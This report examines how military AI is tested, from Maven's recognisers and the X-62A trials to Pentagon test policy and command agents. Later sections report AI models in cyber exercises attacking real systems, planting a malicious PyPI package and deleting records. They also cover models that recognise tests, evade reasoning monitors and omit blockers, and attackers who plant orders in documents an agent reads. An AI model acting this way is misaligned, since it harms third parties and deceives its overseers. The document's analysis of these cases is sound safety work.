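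Weapons software written as rules usually has a specification to test against. If a gun's computer must aim ahead of a moving aircraft, a tester can work out the correct angle by hand and compare it with the computer's answer. Nobody can write an equation for what a tank looks like from the air, so developers train a recogniser on labelled examples. Those examples then serve as the requirement, which omits anything they leave out, and more examples of the same kind serve as the test.

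### What counts as a tank

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects, because teams of analysts watched screens all day and still missed a lot. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The algorithms later had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to the same review.

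That last problem is partly one of specification. A gunner choosing what to shoot would want the software to ignore a wrecked tank, while an analyst counting Russian losses would want it labelled. Two careful people could therefore label the same picture differently and both be right for their own purpose. Developers can specify the correct label in a written guide, but only for cases they have thought of.

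Labellers also make plain mistakes. Suppose two people independently label 10,000 images as "tank" or "not tank", and each is right 95 per cent of the time. They will disagree on about 950 images (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 10,000), which a third person can review. They will both choose the wrong label on about 25 more, and comparing their labels will not reveal these mistakes. In practice the number of shared mistakes would probably be higher, because both people are likely to struggle with the same blurred or half-hidden vehicles.

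### Maven's scores in desert, jungle and snow

Maven went to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, later reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground.

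These are good examples of distribution shift, but they are several years old and are weak evidence about Maven today. They also went out of date quite quickly. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson said that Maven was not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and Maven began to find Russian tanks in the long column heading for Kyiv.

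The comparison with soldiers depends on how the correct answers were established. If 84 per cent means what it seems to, soldiers missed or mislabelled about one tank in six. If soldiers like these had supplied the answer key, a perfect machine would have agreed with them only 84 per cent of the time. Someone must therefore have known independently what each image contained. That is easy on a training range. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which Maven picked out a decommissioned tank from satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. In a war, people may never learn what an image actually contained.

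A system with a lower score can also be more useful. Suppose that one image in ten contains a tank, and that in an hour a soldier can examine 50 images and a machine 1,000. At the reported rates, the soldier finds about 4 tanks and the machine 60. But if the machine also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 images without tanks, somebody has to sort out 45 false alarms. The published percentages don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't show whether soldiers were better off with Maven.

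*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, which combines Maven's detections with other data and passes targets to firing units. The corps gave developers goals instead of fixed requirements and tested new versions in exercises on a 90-day cycle, starting with simulations and ending with live fire. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse in changing weather, developers could improve it quickly. With the system, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000.

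This is much closer to operational testing than scoring the software on stored images, because ordinary users ran the whole process. But the corps judged progress mainly by how efficiently it handled targets, and handling a wrong target quickly would still look efficient. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour. If 20 people working separately shared that load, each would have 72 seconds per decision, about as long as the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado.

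An earlier strike, described in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), shows the difference between labelling an object correctly and deciding correctly whether to attack it. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had labelled the vehicle correctly, but a test set of labelled vehicles could not have measured how well anyone judged whether the people inside were fighters. Shabibi also examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there. The number of strikes it assisted is still classified, so outsiders cannot separate its effect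 from other changes in the campaign.

### Iran and the Minab school

When the war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Maven was processing far more than drone video. GZERO Media (2026) reported that it took in more than 179 data feeds, and that adding language models had raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Manson described a narrower role, in which language models sped up the steps towards a decision but did not find targets in images. Both accounts describe speed, and neither gives an error rate.

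On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In July, CNN reported that military leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by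 late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). What role any particular model played, if any, is not public.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military had not updated its intelligence record. Software can process an outdated record without malfunctioning. A program might have to find building 417 from a target database in a new satellite image. It finds the right building, and a tester who checks the answer against the database marks it correct. If the building has become a school since someone made the entry, both the program's result and the tester's judgement are wrong in the way that matters, and more tests against the same database will never reveal the error.

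A faster process makes more errors of this kind because it lists more sites. If 1 in 200 sites in a database has changed its use since the last check (an invented figure), a list of 1,000 sites contains about five mistakes, even with perfect recognition, and a list of 5,000 contains about 25. People might catch them if they had time to look for signs of a change. But Manson told GZERO that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding, and automation bias makes a hurried check even weaker.

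The only complete oracle for a targeting system is an investigation of what each strike hit. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such assessments a military can't say whether AI tools make things better or worse. Before any strike, though, testers can plant outdated records in an exercise without warning the crews and count how many get as far as a firing order.

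### Flying the X-62A

The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has used the two-seat X-62A for more than two decades to test different flight controls. In early December 2022, developers loaded it with learned software that had previously flown only simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

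There is no reference answer for judging individual manoeuvres in a dogfight. Winning is a rough measure, because a pilot can win after a poor turn if the opponent makes a worse one. The testers did have a good way to recognise dangerous flying, because the X-62A carries a separate system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that the team left this system unchanged when it handed the jet to "these completely unproven robots". He said that every flight was therefore no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

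The Air Force's written rules for mock combat served as a second partial oracle. They set limits such as a minimum altitude and a minimum distance between aircraft, and a tester can check a flight recording against them without judging the tactics. The team also began with defensive manoeuvres before it allowed head-on attacks. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a gap they would close in just over a second if that was their closing speed.

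The learned software changed constantly. Edwards reported more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical changes over 21 flights. An official from the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose team also flew agents on the X-62A in December 2022, said the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new one within hours, because the safety trips made this safe. The official also called live flights critical for finding where the simulator was wrong. This is a sensible way to develop software, and it avoids DarkStar's mistake of trusting a model that the first flight had contradicted.

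But 21 flights of changing software are weak evidence about any one version. Even 21 flights of a fixed program without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate per flight was below about 13 per cent. Three failure-free flights of one version would put the limit at 63 per cent. The safety trips stayed the same, so evidence about them has been building up since the 1990s. The project therefore gave much better grounds for trusting the safety layer than the software pilot it supervised.

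An uncrewed combat aircraft would have nobody aboard to take over after a safety limit disconnected the software, so some of this safety evidence would not carry over. The dogfights took place within visual range, over a friendly test range, against one kind of aircraft. They did not show how the software would cope with enemy jamming, long-range missiles or a group of opponents. A limit that is right for training could be wrong in combat if it disconnects the software halfway through a turn that would have saved the aircraft.

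Later trials have tested other combat tasks. In mid-2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let a learned agent fly a Gripen E fighter, with a pilot aboard, in mock combat beyond visual range. Lockheed Martin has used the X-62A to test software that evades missiles. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* explains that engineers replayed each flight in simulation, compared predicted with actual behaviour, and sometimes loaded revised code onto the aircraft within hours. Missile evasion has a clearer measure of success than dogfighting, because the aircraft either escapes or doesn't. However, the missiles were presumably simulated, so the reliability of the result depends on how accurately they were modelled.

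### How many trials a rare error needs

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials. The chance that it passes *n* trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need 29,956 trials without an error. A test aircraft completing two trials every day would take 41 years. If an error occurs, the testers can continue, but they will need more trials in total.

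| Errors seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

An error rate of one in 10,000 is not an especially strict standard. A system that handled 5,000 targets a day would still make an error every two days on average.

The trials also have to be independent. A drone camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but most of them show the same scene. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

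n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of pictures in each clip and ρ is the correlation between errors within a clip. If the 30,000 pictures come from 100 clips of 300, and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a claim of roughly 1 error in 66.

Errors in the answer key also distort results at this scale. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect recogniser will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 trials, ten times the rate that the testers want to rule out. They would have to investigate every disagreement between the recogniser and the labels, and they would still miss cases where both were wrong in the same way.

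Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials, but it only measures the failure rate in the simulator. A computer could simulate 30,000 dogfights overnight and still miss any failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argued that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and accepted that this could slow its deployment. They also warned that the Pentagon's usual scale of technical maturity can rate an AI system as proven in a realistic setting even though it still fails on inputs unlike its training data.

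A separate safety layer can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the learned software attempts something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, and the safety layer misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous attempts. If the two failures are independent, they occur together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. Showing each rate separately takes only about 300 error-free trials, although testers would have to provoke 300 dangerous attempts to check the safety layer. But the failures may not be independent. A faulty airspeed sensor could cause the software to attempt a dangerous manoeuvre and also prevent the safety layer from detecting it.

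### Metamorphic testing

Testers who don't know the correct output of a program can sometimes check whether two of its outputs are related as they should be. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed this method, metamorphic testing, in 1998. The standard example is a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 radians, but it has to equal the sine of π − 1.234. If the program gives two different values, at least one is wrong.

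For a tank recogniser, the tester might darken a picture slightly, rotate it or change the ground under the vehicle, and expect the same label each time. Swapping the ground in MSTAR images exposed the classifiers' shortcut without any new radar flights. For a dogfighting program, the tester could mirror the situation, so that an enemy on the left appears on the right, and expect a mirrored turn. The tester could also give a targeting system the same site record twice, once dated last week and once dated ten years ago. If the system recommends a strike with equal confidence both times, it takes no account of the record's age.

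The method can also give a minimum error rate without labelled pictures. If a recogniser classifies 12 per cent of its test pictures differently after they are altered, each of those pairs contains at least one error. The error rate across the original and altered pictures together is therefore at least 6 per cent.

It cannot set a maximum, though. A recogniser that labels every picture "truck" passes all of these picture tests, and a sine program whose answers are all double the correct values passes the sine test. Altered copies also don't count as independent trials. Ten versions each of 1,000 pictures provide 10,000 checks but cover at most 1,000 scenes.

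The expected relation may also be wrong. If a picture is dark enough, nobody could see the tank in it, so a changed label is not a fault. Someone has to decide how much darkening is fair. Artificial snow added to a summer photograph may lack whatever feature of real snow confused Maven. In a dogfight, wind or low sun can make a left turn better than a right one. Testers need to know the subject well to choose relations that hold, and they will only check the ones they think of.

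## Language-model agents in command systems: a test subject that changes

The X-62A's developers chose when to rewrite its software between flights, but a language-model agent's behavior can change even if nobody touches its code. The agent uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps, so what it stores this month can alter what it does next month. The Pentagon is now bringing agents into command and control, the work of directing forces and adjusting their orders as a battle develops.

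### What Agent Network is meant to do

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a newer company.

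Agent Network's planned role is broad. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy, describes agents that support battle management "from campaign planning through execution", and MeriTalk lists predictive targeting among the uses. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders make every decision, but an agent that chooses which reports to read and which options to present influences those decisions.

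The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and in the next sentence "aggressive timelines". It doesn't describe the tests.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from defence organisations in the United States, Britain and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. In their account, the case for fielding a system needs a claim about the system, some evidence, and an argument that evidence from the test applies to the system in use. They think agents mainly weaken the argument, which means that an accurate and complete test report can still be a poor guide to the fielded system.

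| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents construct new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are fixed | Agents can gain tools after approval |
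| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | A small variation at one step alters every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory accumulates without any declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Agents reorder their priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents pass each other free-form text |
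| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Agents can work faster than an operator can follow |

Specifiability means that testers can describe a system well enough beforehand to derive tests from the description. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving units. One proposal sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. Another removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who files both under "reassign a unit" and samples one may test only the harmless one. A finer classification would catch this case, but only if somebody had thought to make the distinction.

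Stability means that a description stays true over time. For example, an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding ships and aircraft might carry it over from one watch to the next without marking which parts are observations and which are its own inferences. If it guesses on Monday that a faint contact is a fishing boat, an officer on Thursday has no way of knowing that nobody ever saw one. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory at each handover would restore the tested state but remove much of the reason for having the agent.

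Small differences between runs add up even when an agent has no memory. If two runs of the same task have a 98 per cent chance of agreeing at each step, the chance that they follow the same path through 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Two staffs could therefore get different plans from identical inputs without either making a mistake, and testers would have to judge the full range of plans.

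Composability can fail even when each agent does its own task well. For example, a planning agent might assign supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each could return a sound plan, but the plans might assume different positions for the same forces. The fault would exist only in the combination, as it did with the Navy's cruisers. These agents would also be harder to test than the cruisers, because they write to each other in ordinary language, while the ships exchanged messages in fixed formats that testers could check.

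Richard and colleagues illustrate supervisability with an officer who approves a stream of proposed reassignments. The queue's length depends on how fast the system produces proposals, not on how many staff are available to read them. A rising approval rate could mean that the proposals have improved or that the officer has stopped reading them. Testers could find out which by planting a few bad proposals, much as they could feed false tracks to a Patriot crew.

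### What testing could still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim about how such a system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims for three of the groups, which testing might support once the methods mature:

- **Specifiability.** Testers can define a limited role and setting for the agent. They can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable. Software can check the most consequential actions against written rules before they take effect.
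- **Stability.** Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal variation, and trace the change to its cause. Corrections can reach every place to which the wrong information has spread, in time to matter.
- **Composability.** Testers can measure how far the whole system departs from what tests of its parts predicted. They can observe and test the messages between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the combination.

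The rule check looks the most useful of these because, like the X-62A's safety trips, it stays the same while the agent changes. It works only for rules that someone can state exactly, such as "Do not move a screening unit within two hours of an attack without the commander's approval," so it can't test whether an agent follows an instruction like "serve the commander's intent."

Another proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, with its original memory, and feed it a sample of the live inputs. If the fielded system's answers start to differ from the copy's, the fielded system has changed. The comparison doesn't show which is right, since the fielded system may have learned something true.

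The composability claims will be harder to support. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time, though each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. Richard and colleagues also cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

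The paper tests no command agent. It infers the problems by comparing the properties of agents with written descriptions of test methods. All the documents it uses are public, so classified programs may have solved some of these problems, and its dozen or so interviewees were chosen through personal contacts. Many of the methods it proposes come from preprints on civilian software. It also leaves the supervisability claims for later work, although the Pentagon's promise that commanders stay in charge depends on them. The paper is therefore a good list of what to check, but weak evidence of how often a fielded agent would fail. Some of the eight assumptions were also never quite true of older weapons, since the SLAM-ER missile's configuration changed during its operational test and Patriot crews had turnover.

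### Concurrency without an end

New tools can change a system as much as memory can. In one of the paper's examples, another country's system joins a coalition network and brings its own rules of engagement. Technically this adds only one connection, but it immediately makes the list of approved connections out of date. Each new source also gives an enemy another way in. Language models can mistake retrieved text for instructions, so an enemy could plant orders in a document that the agent is likely to read. A test that uses only friendly documents would miss this countermeasure.

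The model itself may also change, on its supplier's timetable. OpenAI publishes system cards, or safety reports, with its models. In the autumn of 2026 it issued at least four: *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. These four appeared within 75 days, which is shorter than one of the 90-day exercise cycles in which the 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven. They cover several models, so no customer had to change four times, and the Pentagon's announcement doesn't name the models that Agent Network uses. But an analysis from Fudan University describes frontier models on classified US networks as part of a system that the military can continuously access and upgrade.

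An update can improve a model on average but make it worse for a particular user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. For a military planner, the missing file could be last night's reconnaissance report. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding product substantially reduced these omissions, but a command system would have different instructions and need its own test.

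For the B-1B, concurrency ended when the factory delivered the last bomber. An agent that keeps accumulating memory, tools and updates has no final version, so its testing has no end date. On the Budget Office's measure, the share of testing left until after approval approaches 100 per cent, however late the approval comes. If a full operational test takes eight weeks and updates arrive every four, the tested version will be two updates out of date by the time the test ends. The Navy's shortcut of testing only the modified parts doesn't help much, because retraining a model can change any part of its behaviour.

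Faults are easier to reverse under permanent concurrency than they were on the B-1B. A military can withdraw a bad update in hours, which nobody could do with a flawed radar receiver. It can also refuse updates and keep a version it has tested, but it then keeps that version's known faults. Richard and colleagues suggest that approvals should expire and that a measured change in behaviour should reopen them. Nobody has yet established how large that change should be.

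### Simulated targets that were real

In 2026, AI companies discovered that their models had reached real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI was the first to disclose such a case, in which several of its models accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September.

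In each incident, Anthropic had given a Claude model a fictional exercise that required it to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic explained in July that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises. They were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

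In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's and deleted records.

The first fault was an ordinary mismatch between the test setup and its description, as when THAAD's laboratory ran hardware with the wrong software. Trying to open an outside website before the exercise would probably have revealed it. Anthropic initially thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had described their targets as simulated. It changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September,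 and now believes that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and that they acted recklessly.

The best evidence comes from reruns in which investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record, edited the evidence it saw and compared its actions. Stronger hints that the network was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Misconfiguration also can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

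These incidents are weak evidence about how an agent that drafts plans would behave. The models had been told to attack something, they kept to the task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Earlier tests gave no warning, for a reason that applies more widely. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting limits, because employees found it more usable. The released version had behaved slightly worse in tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic now calls the choice a mistake. In a later simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared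 with 39 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 33 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high because an automated tester was actively provoking the models, but the differences show how poorly one version's result can predict another's.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the original record, apparently because the model's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But in another of the incidents, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it, so removing the reasoning is not a general solution.

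### Models that recognise tests

A model can also make the opposite mistake harder to find by recognising a test and behaving better in it. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but it makes a good result weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. OpenAI warned in September that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

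The effect on the inference from test to use is easy to write down. Let *q* be the share of cases that the model treats as a test, *a* its failure rate in those cases and *b* its failure rate in the others. Its overall failure rate is

F = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails 1 per cent of the tasks it identifies as tests and 10 per cent of those it identifies as real. If it correctly identifies 80 per cent of tests, it fails 2.8 per cent of tests overall. If it misidentifies 5 per cent of real tasks as tests, it fails about 9.6 per cent of real tasks.

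Testing can also overstate the average danger. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case, every harmful run involved a model that treated at least part of the situation as fake. If *a* is 10 per cent and *b* is 1 per cent, the same model fails 8.2 per cent of the time in testing and about 1.5 per cent in use. The failures that remain in use are concentrated in real situations that look like exercises. Armed forces rehearse on the same equipment they fight with, so a command agent could meet such situations fairly often.

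Much of this problem is old. Some crews in GAO's 1988 review also knew what was coming, and the formula would apply equally well to a Patriot crew expecting false tracks. But testers can replace a crew that has learned the script with one that hasn't, whereas every copy of a model responds to the same clues. Testers also know roughly what they have told a crew, but they can't list the clues a model has learned in training. A clue may be as slight as a message from a supposed colleague that reads as if a machine wrote it.

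Models are easier to test than human crews in one respect, because testers can restart a model from the same moment hundreds of times, as Anthropic's investigators did, and change one fact between runs, whereas a crew would remember the earlier exercise. A command agent could also run on live data beside a real headquarters for some months, with its output hidden from the staff. It would have no script to recognise, though it might detect the test from the lack of any response to its output. Such a trial would not include the commanders who have to use the agent's options or, in peacetime, an enemy.

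## Whether current Pentagon guidance addresses these failures

The Pentagon's binding test manual for AI excludes generative AI, which the department's new command agents use. For more established machine-learned functions, such as target recognisers, the Pentagon's rules address most causes of past failures, at least on paper. They do least about schedule pressure, which a new strategy increased in January 2026 by requiring the department to adopt new AI models within 30 days of release.

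### Binding rules, advice and deadlines

The Department of Defense's main policy for weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.

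Many weapons are exempt from this review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Another covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt, although its errors contributed to the deaths of three airmen. Exempt weapons still need realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever purchasing route they follow. The directive does not cover unarmed craft, so it probably does not apply to the drone boat that capsized its towboat.

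The second binding document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, armed or not. It concentrates on software trained from labelled examples and excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, is a common way to train software for dogfights. The manual therefore suits Maven's image recognisers much better than an artificial fighter pilot or Agent Network.

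The directive may not cover Agent Network either, because it applies only to weapons. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called it unclear where agents that propose plans to commanders would fall. The general rules on operational testing could still apply to such an agent, but they contain no test method designed for one.

Other documents are advisory. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it. A program manager therefore breaks no rule by ignoring the advice in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) or in the guidebook for autonomous systems that the department issued that September (Department of Defense, 2025). The Chief Digital and Artificial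 Intelligence Office also publishes test methods and best practices, though it has the authority to set policy on how to write testable requirements.

The January 2026 strategy, by contrast, makes testing requirements easier to avoid. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it set the 30-day deadline and created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute.

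| Document | Status | Who can make exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10 limits on full-rate production | Law | Congress would have to change it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding policy | The test office, for systems on its oversight list |
| Developmental test guidebooks | Advice | No exception needed |
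| January 2026 AI strategy | Order to adopt AI quickly | Its board can waive test rules that are not in statute |

The Deputy Secretary's waiver removes the senior review but not the duty to test. The board's power looks wider, because the directive and the manual are both policy. Congress now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It isn't clear that this requirement would cover a board decision to waive part of the manual.

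On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline, warning that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and that an enemy might provoke an accident so that a host country would restrict American bases. Ninety days is enough time to rewrite definitions, but probably not to find out how the existing reviews have worked. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

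### The guidance compared with each cause

| Cause | Operative words | How far they go |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | Testing "must keep pace with the development cadence" (manual) | Not far. The testers have to fit the schedule, and nothing reserves time for them |
| Concurrency | Senior approval again "before fielding" (directive) | Partly. Neither document limits how many units a service can buy before testing |
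| Scripted tests | "realistic operational environments" (directive) | Fairly far, but planners still choose the scenarios |
| Missing countermeasures | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" (directive) | Far on paper. The manual also requires attempts to deceive the AI and corrupt its data |
| Integration | The AI model's "interaction with other DoD system components" (manual) | Partly. The verdict covers one system, not a whole network of them |
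| Neglected operators | Users' "ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" (manual) | Far. This is close to what the Patriot tests needed |
| Weak independence | The test office "reviews and approves exceptions" (manual) | Partly. This applies only to systems on the oversight list |
| Reused test data | Testers "must withhold and reserve the test datasets" (manual) | Far, though without a limit on repeated attempts |
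| Missing oracles | "accuracy, precision, and recall" (manual) | Not far. These measures assume that someone knows the right answers |
| Changing software | "timely detection of data drift" (manual) | Fairly far for recognisers, but the manual excludes language-model agents |

The manual's rules on test data are its most carefully designed. They distinguish the ordinary test set from an independent one that developers may not see. The independent set must share no examples with the others and must include conditions missing from the training data. For MSTAR, this would mean testing a classifier on other kinds of ground as well as the grass it was trained on. A program that followed the manual would therefore have a good chance of discovering, before soldiers did, that a classifier relied on the ground to identify targets.

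Two practices could weaken this safeguard without breaking the rule. The independent set may consist entirely of synthetic images, so a recogniser could pass without being tested on new pictures of real vehicles. Developers could also submit version after version for testing on the same hidden images, which would gradually inflate the best score. Under the manual, the independent set is expected to grow over time, which would help if testers added enough new scenes.

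The manual gives less help with oracles. One method it mentions is differential testing, in which testers run similar programs on the same input and investigate any disagreement. But two recognisers trained on pictures of the same field could share most of their mistakes, so their agreement would prove little. Comparing two programs that read the same outdated target database would not reveal the database's errors either.

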